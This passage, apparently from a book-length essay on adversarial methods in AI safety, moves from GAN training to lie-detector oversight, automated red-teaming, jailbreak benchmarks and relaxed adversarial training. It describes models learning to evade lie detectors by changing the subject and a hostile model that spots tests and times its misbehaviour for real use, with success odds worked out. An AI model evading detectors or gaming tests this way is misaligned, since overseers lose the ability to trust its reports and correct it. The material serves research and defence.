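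The discriminator also has to update often enough to keep up with the generator. If it relearns only after the generator has moved entirely to B, its new scores are 1 for A and 0.33 for B. The generator then switches entirely to A, the scores reverse, and the cycle can repeat forever. The convergence proof rules this out by assuming that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and that the generator changes by small enough amounts.

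The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each image directly. In a real network, each parameter affects many images, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs do not cover this case. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, with neural networks, the game is nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the usual conditions for reaching a global solution do not hold. Training may cycle or settle somewhere other than the equilibrium. Designers use extra discriminator steps, modified objectives and other remedies, but none of them guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

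### The dispute about strange faces

People on an alignment forum argued about what a generator does once its discriminator stops learning. The argument began with an analogy between faces and human values. Machine-learning systems produce convincing faces with nothing important missing, even though nobody could write down a full definition of a face. Some people took this as evidence that such systems could learn human values too.

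Critics replied that producing a typical face is different from finding the image that a face detector rates most highly, and that an AI pursuing good outcomes would be doing something like the second. One participant predicted that if people stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would start to produce weird, nonhuman images. The participant expected the same problem in actor–critic reinforcement learning, where one network, the critic, estimates how well another, the actor, is doing. Once people stop providing labels, the critic stops learning, and the actor may find behaviour that the critic wrongly rates highly.

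Defenders of the analogy replied that it had never depended on discriminators withstanding such a search. One pointed out that setting a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, gives a normal face. Another doubted that aligning an AI requires a grader that can withstand an arbitrarily capable opponent.

The two-outcome example supports only part of the prediction. A generator that produces only B has lost half of the data's variety, but B is an ordinary outcome. To get strange outputs, we have to add an outcome C that has appeared in neither the data nor the generator's output. The formula for the best discriminator gives 0/0 for C, so training has not set a score for it. A real network still outputs some number for C, perhaps 0.9. If the discriminator is frozen and the generator finds C, the generator will switch to it. If the discriminator keeps learning, C's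 score falls towards zero once the generator produces it, because every sample of C is fake.

The dispute therefore depends on whether such images exist and whether training can lead the generator to produce them. There is good reason to think they exist. Goodfellow and colleagues discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them, as evidence that a network can confidently recognise a class in an image with none of the features a person would look for. Testing whether a particular generator would produce one requires an experiment, and the forum participant offered only a prediction.

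Designers can also penalise a generator for straying from typical outputs. Both sides accepted that this helps with faces. One critic objected that it gives up quality for typicality, which matters little for faces but a lot when people want something unusual. He expected a face classifier to struggle to steer an image model towards good faces if the model had been trained on every kind of image except faces.

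### From images to behaviour

Adversarial imitation learning applies the same contest to actions. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists generative adversarial imitation learning among the uses of GANs. The learner takes the generator's place, and the discriminator estimates whether each record of behaviour came from the learner or a human demonstrator. The learner gets more reward when the discriminator more often classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

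A robot arm that learns to pour water this way should, at the ideal equilibrium, pour as the demonstrator does, including any mistakes. But the result can only be as good as the records. If they include the arm's movements but not the water, the arm can get a perfect score by tipping an empty jug over a glass. If training reaches the ideal equilibrium, the designers also can't use the discriminator to check the robot's work afterwards, because it outputs one half for every record.

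If a developer trains a reward model on human judgements and then keeps it fixed while training an AI against it, the reward model has the same weakness as a frozen discriminator. The developer can avoid this by retraining the reward model on new judgements of the AI's latest outputs, including those that exploit the reward model.

This resembles a GAN except in the source of the labels. A GAN's training program can label fake images with certainty, but no program can do the same for bad answers. People have to judge the answers, so retraining cannot remove a trick that fools those people too.

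Developers could be certain of the labels if they treated human-written answers as real and the AI's answers as fake. But the reward model would then give a low score to any answer that people would not have written, even an excellent one, so this method would have the same performance limit as other imitation learning.

### Oversight leagues

A forum proposal called an oversight league is meant to keep the grader permanently ahead of the agent it grades. The two train against each other, but the grader also gets extra learning signals that the agent does not. People supply a fixed set of examples of good behaviour, while the agent's attempts to fool the grader supply a growing set of bad ones. One possible extra signal comes from simulating several future rounds of the contest to prepare the grader for tricks the agent has not yet found.

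The proposer assumed that a capable enough agent can eventually fool any fixed evaluator, and that human reviewers cannot improve quickly enough to keep up. They also assumed that even a small lead would be catastrophic, because the agent could use it to secure its position. In a GAN, by contrast, the generator can get ahead for a few rounds without causing harm, and the discriminator can then catch up.

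Other forum members objected that splitting a system into an agent and an evaluator merely replaces the problem of aligning one system with the problem of aligning two. They also questioned what it means for an evaluator to be ahead of an agent. A crude evaluator that rejects one particular agent by recognising its source code will beat that agent, even if the agent can fool much better evaluators. Skill at this game may therefore not lie on a single scale, and the proposer agreed that assuming it does was probably the most fragile part of the plan.

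The remaining objection was that many standards could fit the initial examples and reject everything the agent had tried so far, and nothing ensures that the contest settles on the one people want. The proposer was also unsure about this and thought GANs gave evidence both ways, since generators get close to distributions that nobody could specify but still produce visibly flawed images.

The mathematics of GANs strengthens this objection. The generator ends up matching the data distribution because the data keep supplying real samples of exactly what the designers want. A league has only a fixed set of good examples. If the evaluator rejects everything else, the agent can only repeat them. If the evaluator accepts some new behaviour, the result depends on how the evaluator generalises from the examples, which the equilibrium theorem does not cover.

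### When a lie detector faces the system it is meant to check

The designers of an image generator want it to fool the discriminator, but an AI that fools a lie detector has deceived its overseers. FAR.AI has run two studies that train a language model against a lie detector, using the same model that people would eventually talk to.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations called DolusChat. Each includes background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one, a company's finance chief asks the company's AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. In the truthful answer, the app admits that a glitch led it to recommend unsuitable content to children, while in the deceptive answer it denies any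 incident and mentions that usage is up 12%.

The researchers used 5% of the dataset to train a lie detector, a simple statistical classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. They then simulated the labelling of the rest. If the detector flags an answer, an expensive and reliable labeller reviews it. Otherwise, a cheap labeller who prefers undetected lies judges it. The simulation gives an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth a reward of 1 and a detected lie a reward of −1. It turns these into choices with the formula

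P(truth beats lie) = exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>truth</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>lie</sub>)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie does so about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave call the procedure SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). They acknowledge that it does not remove the incentive to lie, since the answer with the highest reward is a lie that the detector misses.

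They compared two ways of training the model on these labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs of answers already in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question, scores them with a reward model trained on the labels, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO therefore lets the model explore answers outside the dataset, which DPO largely does not. Three of their training runs show how much this exploration mattered.

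| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector catches 57% of lies, the labelling formula ranks the lie above the truth only about 38% of the time on average. The model trained with GRPO still lied in 93% of its answers, because GRPO let it try different answers and concentrate on the kind of lie the detector missed. DPO models lied at rates closer to the average rate at which the labels favoured lies, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that these models may have been largely unable to learn how to tailor an answer to the detector.

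FAR.AI's summary of the study, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), reports that models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than 80%. A sensitive detector leaves few undetected lies in the labelled data, so the reward model has little chance to learn to reward them. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a stronger reward model with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same detector sensitivity, because the more accurate grader reproduced the labeller's mistakes more closely.

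### What the penalty for change does

The researchers also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between probability distributions. The model is trained to maximise its reward minus *β* times this divergence, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(*R*/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

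Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie one time in ten, and the lie earns one more point of reward than the truth. With *β* = 1, the ideal trained model lies 23% of the time. With *β* = 0.5 it lies 45% of the time, and with *β* = 0.1 over 99.9%. The penalty limits how far the model can follow the incentive to lie but does not reverse that incentive, and how well it protects against lying depends on how honest the reference model was.

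The experiments showed a similar pattern, although their reward model learned its own scale, so the numbers do not carry over. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising *β* from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 90%, *β* mattered much less. At a very weak setting, the model answered every question with the same template, a warning about caution followed by vague "initial reports". The detector was frozen, and the model settled on one formula that beat it, much as the earlier generator settled on producing only B.

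Many of the evasive answers still scored higher on the detector than honest answers did, though below the threshold for flagging. The overseers could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also have caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, and a strong penalty that keeps the model close to an honest one. They also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector that is.

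### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The 2025 study used models with up to 8 billion parameters, which left the effect of larger models uncertain. A larger model's activations might make its lies easier to detect, but a larger reward model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies go unpunished. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted *β* during training so that every model's KL divergence from its reference model was about 0.15.

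When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. The researchers measured these rates with a stricter threshold than they used during labelling, flagging an answer only when the detector was almost certain, so the labelling threshold might have caught some of the remaining lies. Still, 14% is high given that the detector caught nearly all lies during labelling.

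As expected, detectors generally became more accurate with size, and when detectors were less sensitive, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies. The researchers attribute much of the overall improvement to the reference models, which lied less as they got bigger. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, they could not distinguish the reference model's influence on the final rate of deception from the reward model's. The improvement with size may therefore depend on large models being fairly honest before this stage of training.

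In one of their examples, a model gets past the detector by changing the subject. An activist asks an AI assistant how her protest against a technology company is going, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked to the company. One trained model replied with cheerful reassurance that omitted the leak, and the detector gave this reply the maximum score for deception. Another replied that she was doing well, then changed the subject to police patrols and counterprotesters. The detector scored this reply at 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave to an answer that disclosed the leak.

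Retraining the detector on the trained models' own activations made no clear difference to the measured rates. This suggests that the surviving lies were hard for this kind of detector to recognise, and that an outdated detector was not the main problem. However, the detector was updated only once, at the end, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps learning throughout training, so the result is not a full test of using a grader that continues to learn.

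The method also depends on training the detector on data similar to the data it will judge. In their summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, the transferred detector wrongly flagged between 43% and 67%. Each false alarm sends an honest answer to the expensive labeller, so the savings disappear. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged answer without review. It matched the full method in these experiments, leaving roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

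These results may not apply elsewhere, because a formula simulated the labellers, every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie, and anyone who read the background facts could have spotted the lies. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie. For detectors that did not read the models' reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. On prompted lies, the same detectors had improved with model capability across 31 models, according to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Good results on prompted lies may therefore be a poor guide to how well detectors work on a model that has learned to lie through training.

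Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector only to label data, so it affected the model's reward only indirectly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training directly against deception detectors produced both honest and evasive models. Honesty emerged reliably when the detector penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough. Cundy and Gleave note earlier work in which training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning also produced concealment.

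### Answers to the four questions

A GAN's generator learns to produce images that its discriminator will accept. As long as the discriminator keeps up, these images increasingly match the data, which is what the designers want. The discriminator then trains on the images that fooled it. The overseers' safety doesn't depend on which network wins, and ideally neither does. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator learns to produce whatever the discriminator overrates, which may be useless but is seldom dangerous when the output is a picture.

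An AI trained against a reward model searches for behaviour that the model rates highly, and it may find some that the overseers would object to. Retraining the reward model on these exploits can help correct it, provided that reviewers recognise them before they do damage. If the developers have no other reason to expect good behaviour, safety depends on the reward model and its reviewers staying ahead of the AI's search for exploits.

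With SOLiD, training searches for answers that the labelling rule rewards highly, and the most highly rewarded are lies that the detector misses. The overseers would certainly object to these, but they receive only the lies that the detector flags. The missed lies reach the reward model as examples of what to encourage. Safety then depends mainly on a detector that catches nearly everything, along with a penalty that keeps the model close to an honest starting point. If the cheap labellers did not prefer lies, the detector would be more of a fallback.

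## Red-teaming and adversarial training

SOLiD's overseers never saw the lies that its detector missed. In red-teaming, an attacker tries to find such failures, and the overseers collect the ones it finds.

Each round of adversarial training has three steps:

1. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another language model, proposes inputs to the target, meaning the model under test.
2. The target responds, and a classifier or a person decides whether the response is a failure.
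3. The overseers train the target to respond better to the inputs that caused failures, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

In mathematical terms, the overseers want to solve

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*x* ∈ *X*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x*).

Here *θ* stands for the target's parameters, *X* for the set of inputs the attacker may use, and *L*(*θ*, *x*) for how badly the target does on input *x*. The attacker maximizes *L* by searching for the input on which the current target does worst. The training procedure adjusts *θ* to minimize that maximum. Real attackers try only some of the inputs in *X*, so real training only approximates this.

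Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while adversarial training minimises the worst loss, so the two can lead to different models. Suppose one version of a chatbot has a loss of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while another has a loss of 1 on every input. The first has the lower average loss (0.1 versus 1), so ordinary training would select it despite its rare, severe failure. Adversarial training would select the second, which is slightly bad on every input, because its worst loss is 1 rather than 10.

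A red-team attacker works for the overseers, who learn about a fault in the target when an attack succeeds. The target doesn't have to oppose anyone to have a fault. A chatbot that insults people whenever a certain word comes up is faulty, but it may have no wish to insult them and no plan to hide the fault from its developers.

### Looking for flaws in a design

Yudkowsky wants designers to attack their own work. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he recommends the habits of computer security, where people presume that a scheme is broken until it has survived a sustained attack. He describes a programmer who invents a cipher that combines a message with a short, repeating secret string. The programmer imagines a codebreaker seeing the scrambled result and giving up, but a real codebreaker would easily crack it. Yudkowsky thinks people who design AI safety schemes make the same mistake, and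 that they should show their schemes to outsiders because most people are reluctant to search hard for flaws in their own ideas.

One of his examples concerns AIXI, a theoretical design for a general intelligence that maximises a numerical reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from its creators. Hay had looked for a way the design would hurt the people who built it, as an agent of this design would, but he told other researchers what he found instead of acting on it.

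The non-adversarial principle therefore concerns AI systems that search, on their own behalf, for ways to harm their makers. It doesn't forbid anyone from thinking about how an AI might do so. Yudkowsky writes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but he calls that a large "if" and wants designers to look for flaws beforehand because of it.

An automated attacker is a harder case because it is a running program that searches for failures. Whether it breaks the principle under the no-hostile-search reading depends on what those failures would do. A question that makes a chatbot swear during a test doesn't harm the overseers. A prompt that makes an AI agent delete the records used to monitor it could harm them if the agent can access the real records, so the overseers need to run that test on copies of the records.

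### Language models as attackers

Before 2022, people wrote most of these test inputs by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write them for another. The attacker was Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified the target's replies as offensive or not.

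The attacker began with no special training. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as failures.

The researchers then tried to raise this rate. They put successful questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, fine-tuned the attacker on them, and finally used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the classifier's score. In one setting, reinforcement learning produced questions that drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Training had reinforced questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible because they worked well. A stronger penalty for diverging from the initial model made the attacks less repetitive but also less successful.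 With that penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human attackers.

People and models also tended to find different failures. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% from the untrained attacker and at most 19% from those trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated attacks alongside manual testing. They also suggested using the failures to repair the chatbot, for example by removing particular examples from its training data, rewording its instructions or blocking certain phrases.

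An attacker trained on a classifier's scores has the problem described earlier for actors and graders, because it can earn a high score by fooling the classifier instead of making the target misbehave. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an example in which a Llama 2 chatbot was asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The chatbot answered politely that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The toxicity classifier gave this reply a score of 0.99, though few people would call it toxic.

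If a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise treating the outputs it flags as possible failures and having people or other classifiers check them. They consider missed failures worse than false alarms, because nobody reviews the outputs a classifier doesn't flag.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, used adversarial training to try to make it extremely rare for a system continuing a story to injure any of the characters. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explained that injuries stood in for some catastrophic behaviour of a future AI, and that the team hoped to prevent them whatever the input.

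The system used a generator that read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier that blocked any proposal that seemed to add an injury. The classifier was the target, and it failed when it allowed a proposal that did add one.

After training a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the researchers attacked it in three stages. Contractors tried to write stories that included injuries but that the classifier would accept. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased the successful ones. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained a new classifier after each stage.

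| Attackers | Average time to fool the baseline classifier | Average time to fool the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a patient contractor could still find one in under an hour. The remaining failures were milder on average. In a sample of ten successful attacks on the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers attacked the classifiers themselves with different strategies, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had. The times in the table therefore measure how hard the task was for these particular contractors.

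The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not get worse. In a fresh sample of 100,033 examples, every version missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless examples. Blocking these did little damage to the stories because the generator could propose another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues were unsure whether the same approach would work for more open-ended tasks.

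### Training the attacker and the defender together

Nothing in training pushed the attacker that settled on "invisible" to try other attacks, because its target never changed. If the target keeps learning, the attack stops working and the attacker has to find another. Two projects from 2025 trained language models this way, and in both the target is called the defender.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a disguised version of a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. The attacker wins if it gets harmful help or if it makes a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses. Without the harmless requests, the defender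 could win every round by refusing everything.

The paper proves that in a simplified, zero-sum version of this game, no prompt produces an unsafe answer at equilibrium. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and zero for a plain refusal. The defender maximizes this score, while the attacker minimizes it. At equilibrium the defender must average at least zero, since it could otherwise do better by refusing everything. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below zero.

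The proof assumes that the attacker can write any prompt and that training reaches the equilibrium, which nobody can guarantee for real networks. "Safe" also means rated safe by the reward model, so if the reward model rates some harmful answers as safe, the defender can give them at equilibrium.

In the experiments, an attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defenders also improved. For the model Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37%. It fell only to about 50% for a defender that had the same additional training in conversation but was trained only on a fixed set of attacks.

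The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike those in training. In the training game, the attacker sends one message and the defender answers once. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76% to 88% of the tested requests before training and 62% to 80% after, depending on the model.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) argued against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. For the Llama experiments, they used an existing version of Llama without safety guardrails as the attacker, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks.

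Paulus and colleagues also argued that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, and overseers learn nothing about safety from that. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting real help with a harmful request or a polite deflection of a harmless one, which are the failures the overseers wanted to know about. Gibberish is neither of these, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

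They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures give the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of disguised requests (HarmBench) | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a request | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| GCG, which adds strings of often unreadable text | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

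AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, which it was designed to resist, but slightly worse against GCG. The results also depend heavily on the test. Using a different set-up, Liu and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded 30.5% of the time against the original model and 18.5% after Self-RedTeam training.

AdvGame made both models more cautious, so they also complied with fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set of such requests, the Llama model's compliance rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

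Further experiments suggest that the judge was at least as important as the attacker, which can only help to fix failures that the judge recognises. When Paulus and colleagues stopped training the attacker, the success rate on another set of disguised requests rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. When they kept training the attacker but had the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing two, the rate was 30.8%. They think separate scores are easier for the models to exploit.

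The finished attacker is also useful for testing other models. Given ten attempts at each request, it succeeded against the original Qwen model on 55.6% of requests. Someone who stole it could use it against other companies' products, and Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping such models and their attacks in controlled settings.

### What a failed attack proves

Overseers will eventually run a set of tests and find no failures. What this tells them depends on how they chose the tests.

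Suppose the overseers draw 10,000 inputs at random from those that users will send, and the target handles all of them well. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 0.0003, so the overseers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. In 100 million uses, that rate would still mean about 30,000 failures.

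| Random tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

An attacker can find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. Suppose only one ordinary input in a million causes a failure, but one in 100 of the attacker's proposals does. Testing 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker making 10,000 proposals can expect to find about 100. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood saw a similar pattern. Their best and worst classifiers differed by a single mistake on 100,000 random examples, but the differences were clear when people attacked them.

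An attacker loses this advantage wherever it doesn't look. If the target has a second fault that appears only in long conversations, and the attacker sends only single messages, the overseers learn nothing about that fault from 10,000 failed attacks. The limits in the table don't apply to such attacks, because the attacker didn't choose its inputs at random. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about security in *AI safety mindset*, where he says that the failure of every attack on a design so far is only a probabilistic argument that later attacks will fail too.

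### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some failures occur only on inputs that an attacker cannot produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested letting the attacker describe such an input instead, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The approach is called "relaxed" because describing an input is easier than producing one.

Hubinger gives an example, which he credits to Christiano, involving RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, and finding them is far beyond known methods. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains them, in which case it does something terrible. No attacker can trigger the failure, because that would require factoring the number. But somebody may publish the factors years later, and the model can check them with a single multiplication.

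In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker can describe an input without producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. A checker estimates how the target would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the target if the estimated behaviour is bad.

The attacker must not be free to describe just anything. Every model would fail on "an input that makes the model try to kill everyone", because the failure is part of the description. Hubinger deals with this by weighting each description by its probability. The penalty is the largest value, over all descriptions, of

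P(a real input fits the description) × P(the target behaves unacceptably, if the input fits).

Suppose the checker estimates that one real input in a million will contain the factors, and that the target would misbehave on 80% of those inputs. The penalty is 0.8 in a million, or about 80 failures in 100 million uses. Ordinary adversarial training would record no failures. A description that fits almost no real inputs adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the target would certainly fail on those inputs.

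The checker is the difficult part. It has to predict the target's behaviour on inputs that nobody can show to the target, so it would probably need tools for understanding the network's internals. It also has to avoid being misled by a target that only looks acceptable. In Hubinger's version, the checker is an enhanced form of the target, perhaps with people helping it, so a fault in the target might also appear in the checker. He suggests using an earlier version of the model that the overseers already trust, as long as the target can't change enough between checks to deceive the checker.

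### When the target opposes its overseers

The model in the RSA-2048 example could have an accidental fault, but Hubinger is more concerned about a model that has a goal its overseers would not accept and behaves well in training so that they won't change it. Such a model has a reason to look for signs that it is in training. The factors of RSA-2048 would be an unusually reliable sign that it is not in training. A date later than any of its training text might be another.

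When the target opposes its overseers, the attacker looks for inputs that make it misbehave, while the target looks for evidence that an input came from an attacker. Training on successful attacks may also make the target better at spotting them, since each one is an input it mistook for real. Researchers found in 2024 that adversarial training can fail to remove a deliberately planted fault and instead teach the model to hide it.

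Test results are much less informative if the target recognises most of the tests. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 10,000 random tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 100 show how it behaves on inputs it takes to be real, and 100 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3% on its failure rate for such inputs, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 would give. The overseers have no direct way to know how many tests the target recognised, so they may report 0.03% in good faith.

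Even a model that can't tell tests from real use could misbehave at random and hope to do so only after the tests. Suppose it faces *m* tests and *n* real uses, behaves well each time with probability *p*, and succeeds if it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once. Its chance of success is

*p*<sup>*m*</sup>(1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>),

which is highest when *p*<sup>*n*</sup> = *m*/(*m* + *n*).

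With as many tests as uses, a hostile model can succeed at most 25% of the time. With ten times as many tests as uses, that maximum falls to about 3.5%. But with 10,000 tests and 100 million uses, it can succeed 99.9% of the time while misbehaving only about nine times in total. Testing can therefore constrain a hostile model if the tests are indistinguishable from real use and outnumber the occasions when a failure would be disastrous. Hubinger thinks it may be quite difficult to make the tests indistinguishable, because a model looking for differences needs to find only one.

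### From tests to real opportunities

Some tests would be too dangerous to run even if the overseers could make them perfectly realistic. For example, to observe directly whether an AI would seize control of a company's computers, they would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. If they simulate the opportunity instead, they have to assume that the AI would respond to a real one in the same way.

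In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental problem in making an AI's motivations safe. Overseers need an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they can't safely test whether it will. However many safe tests they run, they still depend on the AI's good behaviour carrying over to cases where it could actually take such an option.

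In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith uses the phrase "science of non-adversarial generalization" for what remains after the overseers have ruled out that an AI is faking good behaviour during tests. The AI isn't trying to mislead anyone at that stage, but its motivations may still lead to unexpected behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, and the overseers have to get the generalization right the first time it matters.

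This limits what red-teaming can do. Attackers can still look for faking and measure how well good behaviour carries over from one kind of safe test to another. If an AI trained on attacks in English also resists attacks in Turkish and in computer code, the overseers have some reason to expect it to handle the next unfamiliar case. They still have to judge whether a real opportunity to take control is similar enough to the cases they tested.

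Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. He notes that image classifiers misclassify specially altered pictures that would never fool a person, yet may still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every possible input. This is a lower standard than the one Ziegler described on AXRP, where the hope was to prevent the failure on any input. The difference shrinks if hostile users search for the worst inputs, because the AI will then receive some of them.

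Carlsmith accepts that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how it will behave in a new case. If AIs are smarter than people and have strange motivations, he also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to gain power. He therefore wants tools that show what is happening inside an AI, as well as tests of behaviour. Such tools could give overseers evidence about cases they can't stage.

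### The four questions applied to red-teaming

The attacker searches for inputs that make the target fail according to a judge. The overseers usually want this search to succeed, unless it succeeds by fooling the judge. They receive the results as reports, training examples or both. When the attacker and target train together for thousands of rounds, people may read few of the attacks, and any failures the judge misses don't reach the overseers or the training data. The overseers also need to control access to the attacker so that nobody uses it on a system outside the test.

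Adversarial training also searches for responses that the judge accepts, including some that the overseers would object to. A target might learn to refuse harmless requests, or to give harmful help in a form that the judge doesn't recognise. If the target has goals of its own, it may also look for signs that it is being tested, which the overseers don't want it to find.

Red-teaming is a fallback if the overseers have other good reasons to expect the target to behave well and use attacks to look for mistakes in those reasons. Yudkowsky asks for this sort of scrutiny. But if they suspect the target of hiding its intentions and release it because no attack has worked, they are relying on the target failing to find signs that it is being tested. Their plan then has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's airgap.

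## Prover–verifier games

The adversary in a prover–verifier game tries to convince a verifier model with false arguments. This differs from red-teaming, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. The verifier stands in for the people who will eventually have to check an AI's work, so the designers are training a component to deceive a substitute for the overseers.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

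Prover–verifier games are based on interactive proofs, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, but it can ask questions that the prover could not reliably answer if the statement were false.

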